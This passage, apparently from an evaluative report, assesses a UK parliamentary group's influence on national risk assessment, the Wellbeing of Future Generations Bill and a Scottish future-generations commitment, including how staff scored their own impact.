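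Nobody at the centre of government checked whether departments' plans were any good. The influenza plan did not discuss lockdowns, for example. Hilton and Baylon made six recommendations:

- learn from Covid-19 without preparing only for pandemics
- take an international lead on spending targets and shared practice
- include unlikely, emerging and highly uncertain risks in the assessment
- compare and explain risks more clearly
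- let outside experts review the full assessment
- appoint a Chief Risk Officer with some independence from ministers

The group launched the paper online in February 2021, with forewords by the Conservative MP Graham Stuart and by Charalambous. According to Brian and Hilton, nine MPs attended, including a minister in a personal capacity, along with 14 peers. Nine civil servants and parliamentary staff also came, two of them senior officials who worked on risk.

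Hilton then contributed to *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks published in June 2021 by the think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). The report had a section on AI alongside one on biosecurity. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* also treats pandemics and emerging technologies, including AI, as threats comparable to climate change and perhaps more serious. The group's allies were therefore making the case about AI to government more directly than the group was.

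### The promise in the Integrated Review

In March 2021 the government published the Integrated Review, its strategy for security, defence, development and foreign policy. On page 89, the government promised "to review our approach to risk assessment". The secretariat counts this promise as a result of its paper, and Brian and Hilton give several pieces of evidence for that.

In November 2020, the month the paper came out, Cabinet Office staff emailed that there would be a review of the risk assessment's methods and that the team would be in touch. The staff heard that someone had passed the paper to John Bew, who led the Integrated Review. The Deputy National Security Adviser later wrote to thank Hilton, saying his work had contributed to the review. In June 2021 the government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to research risk assessment.

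The letter is the best evidence here because it came from a senior official with no stake in the group's reputation. It shows that people inside government read the work and found it useful. It does not show that the work led them to review the risk assessment, because officials often thank people whose advice supports what they already plan to do.

There is good reason to think this happened here. At Rees's hearing in July 2020, four months before the paper came out, Earl Howe, a government minister in the Lords, said that the Integrated Review "will look at the risk assessment process". The email of November 2020 also fits a plan already under way, and the launch in Parliament cannot have prompted the email because the launch came three months later. Hilton and Baylon may still have influenced what the reviewers looked at, but they are unlikely to have been the reason for the review.

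### What had changed by the end of 2025

Hilton revisited these claims in December 2025 and found changes that were "incremental, although not transformative". He warned that much of the government's work on risk is not public. The table compares his findings with what the group and the Lords committee had wanted.

| Change wanted | Who wanted it | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A longer view of risk | Group | Some risks now assessed over five years, not two |
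| Less reliance on reasonable worst-case scenarios | Group | Apparently achieved in part |
| Full coverage of unlikely, high-impact risks | Both | Public register still omits some of them |
| Outside challenge to the assessment | Both | Promised in 2023, with no sign that it happened; more scrutiny promised in July 2025 |
| A Chief Risk Officer | Both | A head of resilience instead, without statutory powers |
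| New spending rules for resilience | Committee | No public change |

The public National Risk Register was also more detailed than before, but Hilton noted that it still left out AI risk and supervolcanoes. AI did appear in the National Security Strategy and in the Chronic Risk Analysis, a separate government document on long-running risks. Hilton thought the classified assessment might cover more than the public register, and pointed out that the government was acting as though AI risk was real, for example by funding safety research.

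The government's interest in AI therefore seems to have owed little to the reforms the group asked for. If changes to the risk assessment had prompted that interest, AI should have appeared on the register as coverage of unlikely and emerging risks improved. Other organisations raised the subject directly. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in a briefing paper for CLTR and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, judged the UK "inadequately resilient" to AI risks. Co-author Shahar Avin had spoken at the group's AI meeting in 2018.

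### How the staff scored their influence

The secretariat tried to estimate what difference it had made, whereas most pressure groups report how many meetings they held or how often newspapers mentioned them. It gave each policy change three scores. The first is a low, medium or high rating for how far the change advances the organisation's long-term goals. The second, attribution, is the organisation's share of all the useful work that outsiders did to bring the change about, so the shares of all the organisations involved add up to 100%. The third, the counterfactual score, is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organisation.

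Counterfactual scores need not add up to 100%. Suppose ten organisations each took one step towards a new law, and the law would have failed if any step had been missing. Each did about a tenth of the work, but each can claim a counterfactual score of 100%.

In 2021 Brian and Hilton rated the promise to review risk assessment as high impact, with 85% attribution and a counterfactual score of 67%, meaning they saw about a one-in-three chance that it would have happened anyway. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 57%, though the staff do not do this. The result is best read as a cautious discount on their claim rather than a probability, because the counterfactual score already measures what depended on the group alone.

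The staff acknowledged that the second percentage was uncertain. Before writing the paper, they would have put the chance of a review happening without them below 10%. They raised that estimate because they had succeeded so easily, which made them think they might have been "suggesting things in line with internal government plans". Earl Howe's remark supports that suspicion and suggests a score well below 67%.

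In his 2025 review, Hilton assessed the Lords committee and the promise together. He cut the impact rating to medium, with a question mark, and attribution to 50%, because CLTR and others had worked to get the government to adopt the recommendations. He left the counterfactual score at 67%, so the same multiplication now gives about 34%. Keeping that score is consistent with his definitions if the group's share of the work was indispensable, but he does not argue that it was. If capable allies were pressing for the same thing, the change was probably more likely to happen without the group than he had assumed in 2021.

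A CSER staff member, commenting on the 2021 report, praised the group's help and also credited the government's interest in extreme risks to a network that included the group, CLTR and academics. It is hardly possible to divide credit for such work precisely, so the percentages look more exact than they are. They are still useful because they let readers challenge the staff's judgement, which a list of meetings does not.

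The claim about cost is weaker. Brian and Hilton wrote that the group achieved a major policy success for about every £35,000 it spent. They counted three successes: the Lords committee, the promise on risk assessment and a commitment in Scotland. The group spent £101,500 over the two periods they covered, or just under £34,000 per success. This calculation gives the group full credit for all three, despite the lower scores elsewhere in the same report. It also counts the committee as a policy success, although the first impact report had said that the group had not yet changed any policy or law. If the committee and the promise count as one success, as in Hilton's later scoring, the figure rises to about £51,000. That would still be cheap for a real change in national policy, though the staff warned that later results might be less impressive.

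### Hilton's lessons

Hilton's main conclusion was that the group might have achieved more with narrower requests. It had tried to make government work better in general, and he now leans towards specific policies on specific risks. There is some support for this in the table, which shows that the government made modest technical changes, such as the longer time horizon, but did not create the independent office or change the spending rules. However, small requests are easier to grant, and a technical change may do less good than a new institution.

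He also concluded that after the government makes a promise, someone has to keep asking until officials carry it out. The group stopped doing so as its staff and interests changed. He had feared that its gains would disappear, but found that other organisations had taken over the work. This is good for the policies, but it is also why he lowered the group's share of the credit.

### The unpublished inquiry

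The group's largest research project, an inquiry into how policymakers consider the long term, never reached a conclusion. Charalambous announced it in his PoliticsHome article and chaired its steering committee of MPs and peers from several parties. The inquiry was meant to build on the work of a Lords committee that had found in 2019 that successive governments had failed to plan ahead.

Although the group had no power to summon witnesses, those who gave evidence included former heads of the Civil Service, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a former ambassador to NATO and several former ministers. They also included the Nobel laureate economist Angus Deaton and Michael Marmot, known for his reviews of health inequality. By May 2020 the staff had interviewed nine experts and held five evidence sessions, and eight MPs and 17 peers had attended at least one session. The staff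 expected the report to have a similar effect to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers at CSER, Oxford and elsewhere.

The staff meant to publish the report in early 2021. They missed that date because they extended the inquiry to hear more speakers and gave more time to projects that suited Brian, who had just joined. Hilton does not explain why they never published it after that. The most likely reason is a lack of staff time. Baylon was drafting the report while working for the group about one day a week, and by the time she went full time the group had turned to Ukraine. In December 2025 Hilton described a near-final draft that had very good material but was by then out of date.

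## The campaign for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill

At its annual meeting in February 2020, the group agreed to support Lord Bird's campaign for a law that would make public bodies plan for people not yet born. The group had therefore backed one answer to the inquiry's question before the inquiry held its first evidence session. Charalambous told PoliticsHome readers that such a law would "revolutionise" long-term planning. The campaign, called Today for Tomorrow, became the secretariat's largest job, taking about a quarter of staff time in 2020–21.

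### What the bill would have required

Lord Bird copied the idea from Wales, where a 2015 Act required public bodies to safeguard the wellbeing of future generations and created a commissioner to promote their interests. His bill went through several versions. The one that got furthest, published as UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, dates from May 2021.

Under the Bill, ministers would set national wellbeing goals after a public consultation. Every public body would have to set and meet objectives that served those goals, and report on its progress each year. A body that wanted to change spending, taxation or policy would have to publish an assessment of the effects over at least 25 years, or explain why it did not need one. If the assessment showed harm to its objectives, the body would have to say how it planned to reduce that harm.

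Within a year of each general election, the government would also publish a "futures and forecasting report" that assessed risks for at least the next 25 years and set out each department's plans for dealing with them. A joint committee of six MPs and six peers would examine bills for their long-term effects and propose amendments.

A Future Generations Commission, which replaced the single commissioner of the first version, would review public bodies and make recommendations. Public bodies would have to take reasonable steps to follow these or publish their reasons for doing something else. The commission or any member of the public could take to court a body that failed in its duties, and the court could impose a fine.

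### Whether it would have covered AI

The clauses on risk do not name AI, but several are broad enough to include it. Clause 7(d) would have required public bodies to consider "the need to forecast and manage emerging risks". Clause 16(1)(c) would have required the futures report to cover "high-impact, low-probability risks" and those that "may emerge or grow in the future". CSER's researchers describe the danger from advanced AI in these terms. Under clause 11, a decision to use AI in the benefits system, for example, would have needed an impact assessment if it counted as a change of policy.

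Clause 16 also matches Hilton's complaints that the official risk assessment looked only two years ahead and left out very unlikely events. The clause may well have come from the group, though the staff do not claim that it did. The long title of the first version did not mention a futures report, and the secretariat helped plan the redraft.

Ministers would still have chosen which risks to discuss. The bill would have required them to take account of three expert bodies when writing the report, two on climate change and one on biodiversity, but none on technology. They could have left out anything that might harm national security, and changes made for defence purposes would not have needed a published impact assessment, so military uses of AI could have escaped scrutiny. A private AI developer would have had duties under the bill only when it carried out public functions.

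Lord Bird wrote in his *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2021) that the report was meant to improve the country's preparedness for "existential risk". *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, a critique from within effective altruism, objected that the term appeared only in these notes, which have little legal weight. It quoted CSER's 2018 observation that nobody seemed to be considering such risks under the Welsh Act. It still called the 25-year risk assessment useful.

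### The bills in Parliament

| Introduced | House | Sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Lords | Lord Bird | Debated in March 2020, then lapsed |
| March 2020 | Commons | Caroline Lucas (Green) | Lapsed |
| May 2021 | Lords | Lord Bird | Passed the Lords in February 2022, lapsed in the Commons |
| June 2021 | Commons | Simon Fell (Conservative) | Blocked at second reading, then lapsed |
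| July 2022 | Lords | Lord Bird | Did not become law |

In March 2020 the government said that it could not support the first version of the bill "as it stands", which the staff read as leaving room for a different version. Lucas introduced the bill in the Commons later that month, and her co-sponsors included Charalambous, Fell, Hobhouse and Whitford. The bill would have made medium-sized and large companies consider how their activities affected the country's wellbeing, as she explained in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations* (2020).

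The secretariat then helped redesign the bill to appeal more to a largely Conservative Parliament. The 2021 version dropped the duty on companies. It added the public consultation and gave a minister in each department the job of promoting future generations' interests. It also extended the work of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent fiscal forecaster, to long-term risks.

Lord Bird came first in the ballot for private members' bills, which gave him an early debate on 25 June 2021. Thirty-six peers spoke, and most welcomed the bill. Nobody proposed an amendment, and the Lords passed it on 4 February 2022. The government could let the bill through the Lords and still stop it in the Commons, as Lord Brooke, a Labour supporter, had predicted in the debate. The Commons listed the second reading for 6 May, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill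 [HL] 2021-22*, but the parliamentary session ended before then.

Fell's bill had already failed in much the same way. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 10th September 2021* (2021) records that MPs shouted "Object" when the clerk read out the bill's title that day. A single objection is enough to stop a bill that has no time for debate. The redraft had gained a Conservative sponsor but not the support of the Conservative government.

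### The case against the bill

The three peers who opposed the bill in the June debate were all Conservatives. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), Lord Moylan called it "avowedly anti-democratic" because it assumed that voters could not be trusted with the future. He added that earlier generations had built sewers and railways without such a law. Lord Flight thought the bill tried to control too much, and said that the biggest events, such as Covid-19, always come as a surprise. Covid-19 was a poor example because, as Lord Bourne pointed out, the 2016 pandemic exercise had already revealed a shortage of ventilators.

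Lord Lilley argued that one Parliament cannot bind the next. He also objected that climate policy makes poor people pay to benefit descendants who will be much richer. This is a serious argument against some long-term spending, but it does not apply to catastrophes that would leave those descendants poorer or prevent them from being born.

The government mainly objected that the proposals were too broad and duplicated existing measures. Lord True, the Cabinet Office minister, said he shared the bill's aims but that the Treasury already told officials in its guidance to weigh the wider social value of public spending. He feared that commissioners serving seven-year terms would entrench one view of the future, and that departments would leave long-term thinking to them. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office also cited the bills' "broad scope" and said existing laws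 supported long-term policy.

Lord Bird replied that ministers always say they take the future into account, yet Parliament spends much of its time repairing the damage from earlier decisions. Other supporters pointed to Wales, where Lord Wigley said the Act had led the government to declare a climate emergency in 2019 and to think harder before building roads. Baroness Finlay, who lives and works in Wales, said that it served as a checklist for public bodies and had changed how they thought. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, since the House of Commons also declared a climate emergency in 2019 without such a law.

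Lord Thomas, who had chaired a commission on justice in Wales, supported Lord Bird's bill but thought that the Welsh duties might be too vague to enforce and lacked a proper enforcement mechanism. The 2021 bill addressed this by giving the courts a role, and Lord True then objected that he could not see how legal enforcement would work. Both concerns were reasonable, since public bodies can ignore a general duty that no court enforces, but judges who enforce one have to decide how much weight a policy should give to people decades from now.

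Wales offers some evidence that an office with a general remit can take up AI. Eight years after CSER's complaint, the contents list of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) includes a chapter called "AI & the Future".

### The group's part in the campaign

Lord Bird's office and The Big Issue ran the Today for Tomorrow campaign. Simon Fell's *The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* describes them as powering it, and Brian and Hilton agree that Lord Bird's team led the work. Bird also co-chaired the group, but the campaign grew out of his work on homelessness. He told peers that he had entered the Lords to prevent poverty.

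The secretariat was an active junior partner in the campaign. Its staff met the campaign manager at least weekly, and introduced Fell to the manager before Fell took the bill forward in the Commons. They wrote a joint article for Fell and Lord Bird, contributed to *Facing our Future*, a report on public support for long-term policy, and helped to organise the report's launch, which 20 parliamentarians attended. When the bill passed the Lords, Lord Bird called the group "sterling" and said that his own office had led him. Neither his remarks nor the record of the secretariat's work suggests that the group drove the campaign.

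By October 2021 the staff doubted that the bill was the best use of their time. They suggested concentrating less on it "in its current form" and seeking smaller changes that would move policy in the same direction.

### Counting support

The campaign's best-attended event was Wellbeing Week in January 2021, which the group ran with The Big Issue. Young supporters of the bill held five-minute online meetings with 66 MPs from eight parties, about a tenth of the Commons. Such a short meeting commits an MP to very little, and only 16 parliamentarians afterwards signed a joint letter asking the prime minister to introduce the bill. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, was among the 70 MPs whom Charalambous had listed as supporters in March 2020, but his government never backed the bill.

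The staff also counted how often members used the phrase "future generations" in parliamentary debates. They aimed for four times the 2013 level by summer 2021, and the count reached 3.6 times. Brian and Hilton attribute the rise partly to the staff's briefings and partly to other causes, without estimating the shares. Climate change, the pandemic and a bill with the phrase in its title all gave members reasons to talk about future generations. The count cannot show who caused the rise, or whether members who used the phrase wanted any change in policy.

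Hobhouse's speech in Parliament in May 2021, which the secretariat helped to draft, is better evidence of the group's influence on wording. She called for "a national risk assessment looking forward over the next 25 years", which closely follows clause 16 of the bill. The speech did not change the government's position.

### FutureCheck

The group also tried to do on a small scale what the bill would have required by law. It piloted a scheme called FutureCheck in 2020–21 with the School of International Futures, a non-profit that promotes long-term planning. The group chose bills it considered important, and volunteers assessed how each one might affect people in the future across more than 40 areas. At least one other volunteer reviewed each assessment. The group then sent it to parliamentarians with suggested questions and amendments.

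Brian and Hilton reported mostly positive early feedback on FutureCheck and wanted to raise money to develop it. The group's website links to a completed check of a bill that was about to enter its committee stage. But Hilton lists the scheme only for February 2021 to March 2022, and calls it "a plan". It probably ended when Brian left, since it needed someone to choose the bills, organise the volunteers and find MPs willing to use the results.

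### The Scottish promise

Scotland seemed to offer the group a quicker success. Philippa Whitford, the group's SNP vice-chair, wanted a similar law there. The staff introduced her to Sophie Howe, then the Welsh commissioner, and to charities that might offer support. They also helped to draft a resolution, which the SNP conference passed in November 2020. In its 2021 manifesto, the SNP promised a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill that would make public bodies consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. After the election, the Scottish Greens joined the government, and one of their ministers became responsible for appointing a future generations commissioner.

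Brian and Hilton scored the promise at 95% for both attribution and counterfactual impact. Both figures look too high because they include the work of Whitford, who already wanted a bill when the staff began helping her. The staff also believed that charities had persuaded the SNP to put "sustainable development" in the title instead of "future generations", so other organisations had a real influence on the promise.

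The Scottish government consulted on a bill in December 2023 and then dropped it. Ministers said they could achieve the same aims by strengthening the National Performance Framework, Scotland's existing set of national goals. Carnegie UK (2025), one of the charities the group had approached, said the government had "reneged", and argued that Scotland lagged behind Wales because its framework lacked legal force.

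Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill in March 2025, which would create a commissioner and place a duty on public bodies. The Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025) records familiar objections. The Scottish Government called the bill "unnecessary" and a disproportionate burden on public bodies. Of the 41 people and organisations that answered the question about a commissioner, 28 were in favour, but some respondents worried that the role would overlap with existing watchdogs and lack enforcement powers. The timing was also bad, because the Parliament had agreed in September 2025 that it should not create more commissioners to champion particular causes.

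That December, Hilton wrote that a new commissioner was "somewhat unlikely". Early in 2026, the Scottish Parliament rejected the general principles of Boyack's bill by 91 votes to 25. The SNP voted against it weeks before the next election, as Pickering reported in *SNP vote down Boyack’s Bill*, so the party entered that election without having kept its 2021 promise.
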